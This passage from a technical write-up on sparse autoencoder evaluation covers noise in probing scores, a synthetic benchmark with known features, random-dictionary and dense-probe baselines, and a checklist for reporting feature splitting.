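| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. If a single run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, he multiplied this by 2.78, the cut-off from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

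$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

If one SAE scores 0.02 higher than another on the standard test at k = 1, a single run of each doesn't show which is better. The same gap on sae-probes would be convincing. The advantage of sae-probes varies between SAEs, and on one for Llama 3.1 8B, both tests had a standard deviation of 0.003 at k = 1. Chanin repeated only the evaluation, so these figures leave out variation from retraining the SAE.

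The noise in a splitting count is harder to judge, because Chanin's figures are averages over many tasks and the score for a single concept probably varies more. The noise also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose the latents already chosen cover 85% of the positives, and the next one would raise F1 by 0.04 on an unlimited test set. By the formula given earlier, that latent covers about 7% of the positives, and it needs to cover about 5.3% to reach the usual threshold of 0.03. With 100 positives in the test set, it would fall below the threshold by chance more than a quarter of the time. With 1,200 positives, as for a letter with 6,000 tokens, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Repeated runs are therefore even more important for rare concepts than for letters.

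### Synthetic data with known features

A test can be consistently wrong, so Chanin also needed SAEs whose true quality he could calculate. He used the synthetic benchmark from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, where at most one child of each parent can be present at a time.

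To generate one activation, the program randomly chooses which features are present. Some features are far more common than others, and some are correlated. The program then removes any child whose parent is absent and any surplus siblings. Each remaining feature gets a random strength, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The program multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds a constant to get the activation. About 34 features are present on average.

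The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because researchers expect the same of SAEs on language models. One measure of its quality pairs latents one to one with true features and averages the cosine similarity between their directions. Another computes the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its closest feature.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven levels of L0, and wrote 92 probing tasks. Some tasks were to detect a single feature. Others were to detect a combination of two or three, much as "starts with L" might combine one feature for capital L and one for lower-case l. The table shows the rank correlation between the SAEs' probing accuracy and how well their directions matched the true features. A value of 1 means that the SAEs rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

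| Probing task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One feature too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

"Common" here means among the 4,096 most frequent features, which Chanin assumes an SAE of that width will roughly learn. For single features, the correlation falls at k = 16 because nearly every SAE has an accuracy above 0.99, so the scores barely differ. For combinations, k = 16 works best, presumably because the probe needs several latents. The best k therefore depends on how many features make up the concept, which is unknown in a language model.

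The bottom row is a control. It covers features the SAE hasn't learned, so the correlations should be low, and they are. But when Chanin made all features more frequent, the correlation for rare features at k = 16 rose to 0.73. A probe can apparently detect such features through other latents that tend to be active at the same time, so a good probing score doesn't prove that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

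Agreement with the other quality measure was weaker. For single features, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the latents' own F1 was 0.31 at k = 1, 0.46 at k = 4 and −0.22 at k = 16. Chanin considers a test successful if it tracks either measure. He notes that a probe can learn its own cut-off for each latent, so a latent being active too often does little to lower probing accuracy. That is reasonable for ranking dictionaries, but F1 is more relevant to someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, and probing accuracy is a poor guide to F1.

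The probe also doesn't use the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Standard probing accuracy at k = 5 fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. So no sparse-probing score can detect how absorption changes a latent's decoder direction.

In the synthetic data, every feature is a linear direction by construction, so a low score can't mean that the concept was missing or non-linear. But the latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the full activations reached 0.974. Part of this gap comes from how they scored the two methods. The regression learned from labels and used the best cut-off for each feature, whereas a latent counted as a positive prediction whenever its value was above zero. The synthetic features are also simpler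 than what a language model represents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails on it is unlikely to do better on a real model.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Researchers who improve SAEs usually compare versions that differ in one setting. To check whether the tests can tell such versions apart, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each version from three random starting points. On standard probing at k = 1, a different version scored best for each starting point, so someone who trained each version only once would have picked a winner largely by chance. The sae-probes results at k = 1 and k = 5 did reflect real but small differences between the versions.

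Standard probing also ranked the four versions differently at k = 1 and k = 10, with a rank correlation of −0.4. Four versions are too few to read much into this, since 9 of the 24 possible orderings would give a correlation of −0.4 or lower. Some of the disagreement could also reflect splitting rather than noise, because a dictionary that splits concepts into clean pieces would do badly at k = 1 and well at k = 10.

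Chanin left SAEBench's absorption score out of the audit because it measures a specific failure, not overall quality. He didn't test the 0.03 splitting rule either. His results are a good reason to distrust small differences between dictionaries, but they don't show how often a repeated run would change the number of splits for a concept.

Two SAEs can also have similar probing scores but mostly different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. At every size, probing accuracy at k = 1 was close to that of the 500-million-token version, and sometimes higher. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, had a close match in the 500-million-token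 version.

More data might not raise the match much further. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features. A splitting count describes particular latents, so a count from one SAE may not hold for another, even if the two have the same average score.

### Ordinary probes as a baseline

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them might learn faster or generalise better than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They compared SAE probes that used 16 or 128 latents with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a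 random negative one.

For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, as if choosing a method for a new task. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have favoured the SAEs. The researchers did this selection once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't help when training data were scarce or when one class was rare. With deliberately wrong labels in the training data, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on average.

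Sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Translating the sentences into French lowered the AUC to 0.64, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A splitting study that used only English examples would have found a single, nearly perfect latent and no missed cases.

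An earlier Anthropic report found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat ordinary last-token probes in 19.6% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens and chose between last-token and combined probes for both types. Most of the SAE probes' apparent advantage came from comparing them with probes that used only the last token.

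Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, made a similar comparison at k = 1. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on activations from three small language models, taken just before the final layer, which turns activations into next-token scores. For each class in three text datasets, they chose the single best latent on 600 texts and tested it on 1,200 others. They did the same with single raw coordinates, which were derived from the final layer's weights. The raw coordinate had a higher average AUC in all 18 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.1838.

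The 18 results are not independent, because they come from nine model-dataset pairs and each raw score appears twice, once for each of two sparsity levels. The number of raw coordinates to choose from also differed from the number of latents. The researchers trained each SAE on only 2,400 texts, so the results show little about SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. They do show that a good single-latent detector isn't evidence for an SAE until someone has also tested a single raw coordinate.

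### Random dictionaries

Beating a random dictionary should be easier than beating a supervised probe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of partly random SAE for real language models. The first kept its decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. The second kept its encoder directions random but learned its thresholds and decoder. The third could adjust its decoder directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The paper reports a sparse-probing score of 0.69 for these baselines and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents were also close, at 0.87 and 0.90.

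These baselines are less random than they may sound. The first trains its whole encoder, which is the only part of an SAE that a sparse probe uses. In the third, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that starting value. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the third baseline has a lot of room to learn real features.

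Chanin used a stricter control, making all the weights random and tuning a single threshold to match the original SAE's L0. Standard accuracy at k = 5 fell from 0.858 to 0.744, a large drop compared with the variation between repeated runs. Training clearly improves the latents, but a score of 0.80 is only 0.056 higher than that of a dictionary with random weights.

Random units can also produce steps in the F1 curve. In the 2023 comparison of selection methods on neurons, the average F1 of randomly chosen neurons rose by 0.056 from k = 1 to k = 2. The 0.03 rule would count that as a split, but F1 rose because two weak predictors are better than one, not because a feature had split between the neurons. A minimum F1 of 0.4 wouldn't exclude this case, but comparing the curve with one from a random dictionary would.

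### How far the criticisms reach

*Position* replies that the negative results concern tasks where people already know the concept and want to detect it or act on it. Discovery aims to find concepts that people don't already know, and an ordinary probe can't suggest a concept that nobody has labelled. SAEs may therefore still be useful for exploration, even though they do worse than ordinary probes on labelled tasks.

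The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer every criticism. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to look for faults in their datasets, which is close to discovery. In a set of human and AI-written texts, they noticed through a latent that responded to punctuation that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They later found that the tokens that most activated an ordinary probe would have shown them the same thing. In a set of sentences labelled for grammar, both methods revealed wrong labels, but a single latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression did. The random baselines are also relevant to discovery, because people explore an SAE by reading descriptions of its latents, and the latents of partly random SAEs were almost as easy to describe as those of fully trained ones.

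Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only a little, and they don't present their results as a judgment of SAEs in general. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the shortfall on synthetic data is a reason to keep improving SAE designs, since the features can't be the cause of that shortfall.

An SAE probe doesn't have to outperform a dense probe to be useful for counting splits, because the aim is to learn how a particular dictionary represents a concept, and a dense probe has no latents to count. But the concept is already known and labelled, so an unstable count, or one that a random dictionary reproduces, can't be defended on the grounds that SAEs help discover unknown concepts.

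### What a report of splitting should state

1. Define the concept, name the source of the labels, and describe the negatives. Give the share of positives in the test set, and the languages and kinds of text it covers.
2. Name the method that selected the latents, with its settings, and say whether it allowed negative weights.
3. Show F1, precision and recall at every k, not only the final count.
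4. Give the count at thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. If it goes from six to two to one, report that range and don't choose a single number.
5. Repeat the analysis with at least five random divisions of the data, and say how often each count came up. If possible, repeat it on an SAE with the same settings and a different starting point. Otherwise, limit the claim to the one SAE.
6. Give the F1 of a dense probe on the same test examples. If 15 latents reach 0.80 and the dense probe reaches 0.97, the count leaves out much of what the model represents about the concept.
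7. Show the same curve for a random dictionary with the same width and L0, and say which of its weights were random. A step that also appears there isn't evidence of a split.
8. Report how many positives activate none of the counted latents, list examples, and name any other latents that carry the concept's direction on them.
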